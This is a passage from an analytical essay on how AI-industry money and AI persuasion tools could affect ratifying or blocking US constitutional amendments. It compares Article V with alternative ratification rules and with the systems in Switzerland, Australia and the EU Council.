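These figures mostly cover races for Congress. Groups usually report spending on state legislative races to state agencies, so federal filings don't show how much AI money reached the legislators who would vote on ratification.

The two networks' combined spending comes close to the $140 million it would cost to block an amendment at the assumed prices. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the elections by himself. A few wealthy donors might therefore be able to afford a blocking campaign even if AI tools saved them nothing.

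Money helps a faction less when its opponents have as much. In the model where each side tries to win back the other's legislators, a faction that spends first needs about 2.5 times its opponents' budget to block an amendment and 15 times to ratify one. Public First spent about 1.2 times as much as Leading the Future. If the two networks took opposite sides on an amendment, neither would have nearly the lead that a faction spending first needs.

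### Small states or large ones?

The AI groups seem to have chosen most of their targets for reasons other than low population. By the time of the Scripps News report, Leading the Future had spent money on 36 House and Senate races, with clusters in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building many data centers. Its most prominent target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the main writer of California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, the main writer of Colorado's.

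The table shows some of the races that drew AI money. Its figures come from NDTV Profit, UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026).

| Candidate | Race | Size of state | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | House primary, New York | 12 largest | $15 million for, $8 million against | Lost |
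| Darline Graham | Senate, South Carolina | Medium | More than $4.1 million for | Lost |
| Scott Wiener | House, California | 12 largest | $3 million for | Won |
| Byron Donalds | Governor, Florida | 12 largest | More than $2 million for | Won |
| Valerie Foushee | House primary, North Carolina | 12 largest | More than $1.6 million for | Won |
| Aaron Flint | House, Montana | 13 smallest | More than $500,000 for | Lost |

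Leading the Future did put some money into smaller states, pledging $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that in September it announced another $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states such as Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota.

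All six states have fewer people than the average state. The Senate, like Article V, gives every state equal votes, so a group trying to win over senators has a similar reason to look for cheap states. But the two pledges came to only $4 million, and many of Leading the Future's candidates were expected to win anyway. It may have been backing likely winners more than looking for low prices.

Both networks concentrated on primaries. They spent $50.7 million there and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The same strategy would make sense for a faction trying to win state legislatures, since winning a safe seat's primary takes far fewer votes than winning a contested general election.

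These results are not good evidence that money reliably wins elections. Of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future supported, 41 won or were ahead, but many of them had safe seats. Public First's candidates won 10 of their 17 races. In the Bores primary, the most direct contest between the two networks, the side that spent about half as much won. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

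Helping to elect politicians doesn't guarantee their votes either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Donalds, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. A faction seeking ratification would need thousands of legislators to vote for one particular resolution.

### How voters and opponents can respond

Rivals can often buy the same tools. Javaid reports that Convos, the company behind Wisconsin's AI assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to reach more than 100 in 2026. Experts told her that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, so Republicans may have an advantage for a while. If both sides can use equally good AI, neither gets more for its money, and in the model blocking still requires a lead of about 2.5 times and ratifying a lead of about 15 times.

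A lasting advantage would help blockers first. If AI made the faction's dollars go three times as far as its opponents' dollars, the faction in the same model would need five times its opponents' budget to ratify an amendment but slightly less than their budget to block one. Three is probably too high, because it comes from an experiment with donations of up to £1 and ignores the cost of getting people to talk. But even a smaller advantage could let a faction block an amendment when it otherwise couldn't afford to, while ratifying one would remain too expensive.

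Voters may also turn against a campaign they associate with AI. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores. Open support from AI companies could therefore hurt an amendment, though the backlash would hurt a faction less if people didn't know who was paying.

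*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the US and UK to judge a description of political outreach conducted by either a person or a chatbot. People found the chatbot less acceptable and trusted the organization using it less. They were reacting to a description, though, and may respond differently to a helpful conversation.

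Telling people that they are talking to AI may not make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that identified itself as AI and one that claimed to be human. An explicit warning works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings on about 3,200 Americans before they talked to an AI system that tried to change their views. The warnings reduced its effect by about 46%. Opponents who warn people in time could therefore weaken an AI campaign without building their own.

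North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose in their first message that the recipient is texting with a virtual assistant. But companies selling these services told Javaid that their clients prefer not to talk publicly about using them. A disclosure in a text message reaches only the people who were texted, so opponents might not know how many people received the message.

Exposure can also come too late. California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the air-quality comments in March 2026, nine months after the vote, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). A legislature that rejected an amendment because of such letters could still ratify it before the deadline, but it might not be able to undo a ratification. The faction would need 37 other states, however, and a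 scandal in one of the first could alert legislators in the rest before they voted.

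## Amendment rules that would raise the minimum share

A faction with better AI or more money than its rivals would probably gain the power to block an amendment before it gained the power to ratify one. A different amendment rule could make both harder. Any such rule determines the smallest share of Americans able to ratify an amendment, which is 40.4% under the current rule, and the smallest share able to block one, which is 4.4%.

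As long as every state has one vote, the number of states needed to ratify and the number needed to block add up to 51. Requiring fewer states to ratify therefore makes blocking harder but lets a smaller minority of Americans ratify.

A rule that also counts population can avoid this trade-off. If population is a second requirement, a minority can no longer ratify an amendment, but opponents in 13 small states can still block one. If population is an alternative way to ratify, blocking becomes harder because opponents have to defeat both routes, but a minority can still ratify by the existing one.

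### Weighting each state's vote

Since 1999, Suber has favored weighting each state's vote on ratification by its population. He doesn't say what share of the weighted vote an amendment should need. If it were three-fourths, the ratifying states would have to hold at least 75% of the population, and states with just over 25% could block ratification.

Small states would no longer provide the most votes for the money, because Wyoming would have 0.17% of the vote and California 11.5%. At the prices assumed earlier, $5 million per state plus $5 per resident, blocking an amendment would cost about $450 million instead of $140 million, and ratifying one about $1.4 billion instead of $879 million.

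But weighting states by population would also reduce the number of states and legislators needed to block an amendment. California, Texas and Florida hold 27.7% of the population, so one chamber in each would be enough. Majorities in their three senates, 58 senators in total, could block an amendment, compared with roughly 180 state legislators under the present rule.

This would matter more if AI made it much cheaper to persuade each resident. With a fixed cost of $5 million per state, blocking through three large states under weighted votes would cost less than blocking through the 13 smallest under the present rule if the cost per resident fell below about 65 cents. Above that, weighted votes would make blocking more expensive. If the cost per resident fell to zero, blocking would cost $15 million under weighted votes and $65 million under the present rule.

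Weighting would not stop legislators from defying their voters either. In the extreme case where a quarter of a state's voters elect a majority of its legislature, about 19% of voters could ratify an amendment and about 6% could block one. Those shares are still well above today's 10.1% and 1.1%.

### A national referendum

In 1987, Suber preferred a national referendum because it would remove the effects of state boundaries and unrepresentative legislatures. If an amendment needed 75% of the votes, just over 25% of voters could block it, wherever they lived.

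He insisted that a referendum would have to replace the present methods of ratification. If state legislatures could still ratify, the smallest states could bypass the referendum.

Suber also worried that a referendum might make amendments too difficult, and suggested requiring approval from either 75% of those voting or 67% of those eligible to vote. The second option would almost never help, because it is easier to meet than the first only when turnout exceeds about 89%, far above the turnout in any modern American election.

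Suber's 75% requirement could make it harder to pass even popular amendments. The closest the country has come to a national vote on an amendment was in 1933, when voters elected delegates to state conventions on repealing Prohibition. About 73% of voters chose delegates who supported repeal, so repeal would have failed under this requirement.

He changed his mind about referendums because he came to trust representatives more than voters on constitutional questions. Legislators had not stopped Prohibition, he wrote, but they had so far stopped amendments to ban most abortions, ban flag burning and permit school prayer. Someone who supported those amendments would probably see this as a reason to oppose his new proposal.

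A referendum would prevent a faction from targeting small chambers or states that take few people to win, but it would make mass persuasion more valuable. The persuasive effects of a conversation with AI mostly fade within months, but this matters less to a campaign that needs people's support on only one day.

### Requiring both people and states

Suber suggested requiring an amendment to win 75% of the vote nationwide and 51% in each of three-fourths of the states, so that a few populous regions could not rule the rest. He thought this would give the small states a veto but not a "superminority veto", his term for a veto by states with less than a quarter of the population.

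He was wrong about that. If just over 49% of voters in each of the 13 smallest states voted no, the amendment would fail even if everyone else in the country voted yes. Assuming equal turnout, those no voters would be about 2.2% of the national electorate.

A simpler reform, a population floor, has the same problem. An amendment would still need 38 state legislatures, but the ratifying states would also have to hold at least half of the population. The minimum ratifying share would rise from 40.4% to 50%. The minimum blocking share would stay at 4.4%, because 13 refusals would still leave only 37 states. Raising the floor to 60% or 75% would not change the minimum blocking share.

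A floor would also give large states a veto that they don't have now. The nine most populous states hold 51% of the population, so together they could block an amendment. A faction trying to ratify an amendment could no longer rely on the 38 smallest states, but at the earlier prices its costs would rise only from $879 million to about $1.04 billion. A faction trying to block one could follow the same plan as before.

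### Why sorting no longer finds the minimum

Adding up the populations of the smallest states gives the minimum ratifying share under Article V because replacing a larger state with a smaller one always lowers the total. If the ratifying states also had to contain a minimum share of the population, the same replacement could put the group below that minimum.

Suppose five states have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 million people, and an amendment needs at least three states that together hold at least half of the 20 million people. The three smallest states have only 6 million. Adding the next smallest brings the total to 12 million, which is enough, but the states with 1, 3 and 6 million also qualify, with exactly 10 million. Adding states in order of size misses this group because that method would include the state with 2 million before the state with 3 million.

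The same difficulty arises with the real states. If California replaces Washington among the 38 smallest states, the group holds 49.6% of the population. If Virginia also replaces Arizona, the group is about 110,000 people short of half. If Virginia replaces Tennessee instead, the group is just over half. Finding the best combination requires a computer search, but there are so many possible groups that the answer will be extremely close to 50%.

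The minimum blocking share is still easy to find. Opponents need to defeat only one of the two requirements, so we can work out the smallest group that could defeat each and take the smaller group. In the five-state example, that group is the three smallest states, with 6 million people.

### Switzerland, Australia and the European Union

Switzerland and Australia both require two majorities to amend their constitutions. A Swiss amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the country's equivalent of states. Six cantons have half a vote each, so the cantons have 23 votes between them. A tie counts as a rejection, so 11½ votes can block an amendment. On recent population figures, the least populous group of cantons with that many votes holds about 17.5% of residents.

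An Australian amendment must pass Parliament and then win a majority of voters nationwide and in at least four of the six states. Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia, which together have about 20% of the population, can therefore block one.

The Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote, has a similar rule for many ordinary laws. At least 55% of the members (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) explains that many of the earlier changes to the Council's rules reflected large countries' concern that new members would dilute their votes.

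Any 13 EU countries can block a law, and the 13 smallest have about 10% of the EU's population. Four or more countries can also block one if they have more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy can't block a law by themselves, so the other 24 countries can pass one with only about 53% of the population. That is the smallest share that can pass a law, and it would be 65% without the four-country minimum.

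| | Votes needed from states or members | Smallest share able to approve | Share living in the smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 of 50 | 40.4% of residents | 4.4% |
| EU Council | 15 of 27 | 53% of residents | 10% |
| Switzerland | 12 of 23 | just over 50% of voters | 17.5% |
| Australia | 4 of 6 | just over 50% of voters | 20% |

Because the Swiss and Australian votes are referendums, opponents need only about half of the voters in the blocking states, or roughly 9% of the national total in Switzerland and 10% in Australia. The comparable American figure is 2.2%, which is a bare majority of the people in each of the 13 smallest states.

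The blocking shares are higher in these countries mainly because they require a smaller fraction of their states to agree. If the United States required a national majority and 26 states, blocking would take 25 states, and the 25 smallest hold 16.1% of the population. The three-fourths requirement seems to protect the country from hasty change, but it also lets states with a smaller share of the population block an amendment.

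Double-majority rules sometimes block proposals that win a national majority. In 2020, a Swiss proposal to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Australians have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments, and five of the 37 that failed won a national majority but not a majority of states.

### Should the threshold fall as the country grows?

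A fixed fraction can become harder to reach as the number of voters increases, because small groups are more likely to produce a lopsided result by luck. Dixon and Holden illustrate this by imagining that each member of a legislature tosses a coin to decide how to vote. The chance of a two-thirds majority is 50% with three members, 34% with six, 8% with 24 and below 1% with 100.

By the same calculation, the chance that enough states would agree to an amendment under Article V was about 1 in 22 when ten of the original 13 had to agree. It is about 1 in 6,500 now that 38 of 50 must.

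In an earlier paper, Dixon and Holden estimated how much the thresholds would have to fall to offset this effect. Assuming that the original requirements were ideal for their time, they calculated that the equivalents today would be 53% of the House, 59% of the Senate and 62% of state legislatures. They concluded that several failed amendments would probably have passed under those thresholds.

The effect of having more states depends on how popular the amendment is. If each state had an 80% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of reaching the three-fourths threshold would rise from about 75% with 13 states to 81% with 50. With more states, the share that ratifies tends to be closer to average support, which helps an amendment if that support is above three-fourths and hurts it if support is below. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because states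 influence one another and respond to the same national events.

Dixon and Holden tested their argument on 4,372 yearly observations of 41 US state constitutions. They found that states with larger lower houses amended their constitutions less often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of members was associated with about 2.7 fewer amendments per decade, a drop of roughly 15%. Population had no clear effect. When they compared each constitution's total number of amendments instead of yearly figures, the relationship with the size of the legislature was not statistically significant.

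They suggest a sliding scale that would lower the required majority by about five percentage points for each standard deviation of growth in the legislature, but never below 50%. They assume that every increase in the required majority reduces amendments at a steady rate, and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this assumption. Their data give reason to doubt the assumption. A three-fifths requirement was associated with about six fewer amendments per decade than a simple majority, but the stricter two-thirds requirement was associated with only 2.4 fewer.

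Lowering the ratification threshold to 62% of the states would also let a much smaller minority ratify, though it would make a small-state veto harder. Ratification would take 31 states, and the 31 smallest hold about 26% of the population. Blocking would take 20, and the 20 smallest hold about 10%.

### The National Constitution Center's proposal

In 2022, three teams of scholars, one conservative, one libertarian and one progressive, agreed on a new version of Article V. The National Constitution Center had asked them to draft amendments together, and each proposal needed six of the nine votes, including at least one from every team. *The NCC's Constitutional Convention Reports* (2022) includes their discussion.

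Congress could propose an amendment by three-fifths of each house instead of two-thirds. Ratifying it would take either two-thirds of the states or any group of states with three-fourths of the population. Changing the composition of the Senate, which Article V now protects, would take three-fourths of the states.

Caroline Fredrickson, who led the progressive team, said the population alternative was meant to stop a small minority from thwarting an amendment with broad support. It would do that, because opponents of an ordinary amendment would need at least 17 states that together hold more than 25% of the population. Without the alternative, the 17 least populous states could block an amendment with only 7.4% of the population. The National Constitution Center's press release, *Bipartisan Group of Scholars Convene and Present Five Constitutional Amendments* (2022), leaves the alternative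 out.

However, the proposal would make minority ratification easier because the 34 smallest states, with 31.6% of the population, could ratify an amendment. The House would still be a safeguard for amendments that Congress proposes, since three-fifths of its members represent about 60% of the population.

The table compares the main options for the United States. Referendum figures are shares of voters, and the others are shares of residents.

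| Ratification rule | Smallest share able to ratify | Smallest share able to block |
|---|---|---|
| 38 states (Article V) | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| 38 states with at least half of the population | 50% | 4.4% |
| 31 states | 26% | 10% |
| 34 states, or states with three-fourths of the population | 31.6% | 25% |
| Three-fourths of state votes, weighted by population | 75% | 25% |
| 75% of votes in a national referendum | 75% | 25% |
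| 75% of votes nationwide and 51% in each of 38 states | 75% | 2.2% |

Earlier reformers were more concerned about legislatures than about small states. In 1913, Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin proposed letting a simple majority of both houses of Congress, or applications from ten states, start the amendment process. Voters in each state would then decide on ratification. Feingold and Prindiville's *Using the Tools We Have* connects his plan to widespread discontent with state legislatures at the time.

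### The case for keeping the present rule

Article V already takes population into account when Congress proposes an amendment, because two-thirds of the House represents about 65% of the population if every member votes. That is more than a 50% population floor would require, so such a floor would matter most for amendments that a convention proposed, or that Congress supported but the large states' legislatures did not.

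History also supports defenders of the current rules. States that together hold a minority of the population have never ratified an amendment on their own, so a reform meant only to prevent this would address a problem that has not yet occurred.

Another reason for a high threshold is stability. Ilan Wurman, who led the conservative team, cited Madison's reply to Thomas Jefferson's idea that each generation should write its own constitution. Madison feared that frequent changes would weaken people's respect for the document. Wurman largely agrees, but he thinks the present rule is somewhat too strict, which encourages judges to update the Constitution through their decisions.

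These arguments support a demanding rule better than they support equal votes for states. Weighted votes with a three-fourths threshold would also be demanding, but would not let 4.4% of the population decide. The best argument for counting states is that it requires support from many parts of the country, whereas weighted votes would let the 20 most populous states decide. Suber suggested his double requirement to address this concern, but it brings back the small-state veto.

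### Getting a new rule past the old one

Any change to Article V would itself have to pass under Article V. The philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause cannot logically be used to change itself. Suber replied that a logical difficulty is not necessarily a legal one, and that the amendment clauses of 48 state constitutions had been used to change themselves without challenge.

The political difficulty is greater, because weighting votes by population would give the 17 states with above-average populations more influence and the other 33 less. Supporters would need at least 21 of those 33 states to vote against their own interest, and any 13 of them could block the change. A convention would not avoid this, since its proposals also need ratification by 38 states. Supporters could do without those votes only if Congress admitted enough new states to outvote the existing ones.

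Congress also seems unlikely to propose such an amendment. Its members have introduced more than 1,400 amendments since 1992, according to the National Constitution Center's *Newly proposed constitutional amendments face steep challenges*, and none has won two-thirds of both houses. In *Article V After 230 Years*, Levinson sees essentially no chance that representatives who owe their seats to the present system of House elections would vote to replace it.

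In 1999, Suber was certain that small states would refuse to give up their advantage, but in the same notes he hoped that most of their residents would respond to an appeal to "play fair". There is some precedent for groups giving up power. Suber points out that white voters' representatives ratified the Fifteenth Amendment and men's representatives ratified the Nineteenth. In 1913, state legislatures also gave up their own power to choose senators. The five small states in the national popular vote compact stand to lose influence too, but all five have Democratic legislatures, so a reform that seemed to help one party might still fail.

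A population floor would have the best chance of adoption, because small states would keep their veto and lose only the power to ratify an amendment without the large states, a power they have never used. It would not stop a faction that only wanted to block amendments.
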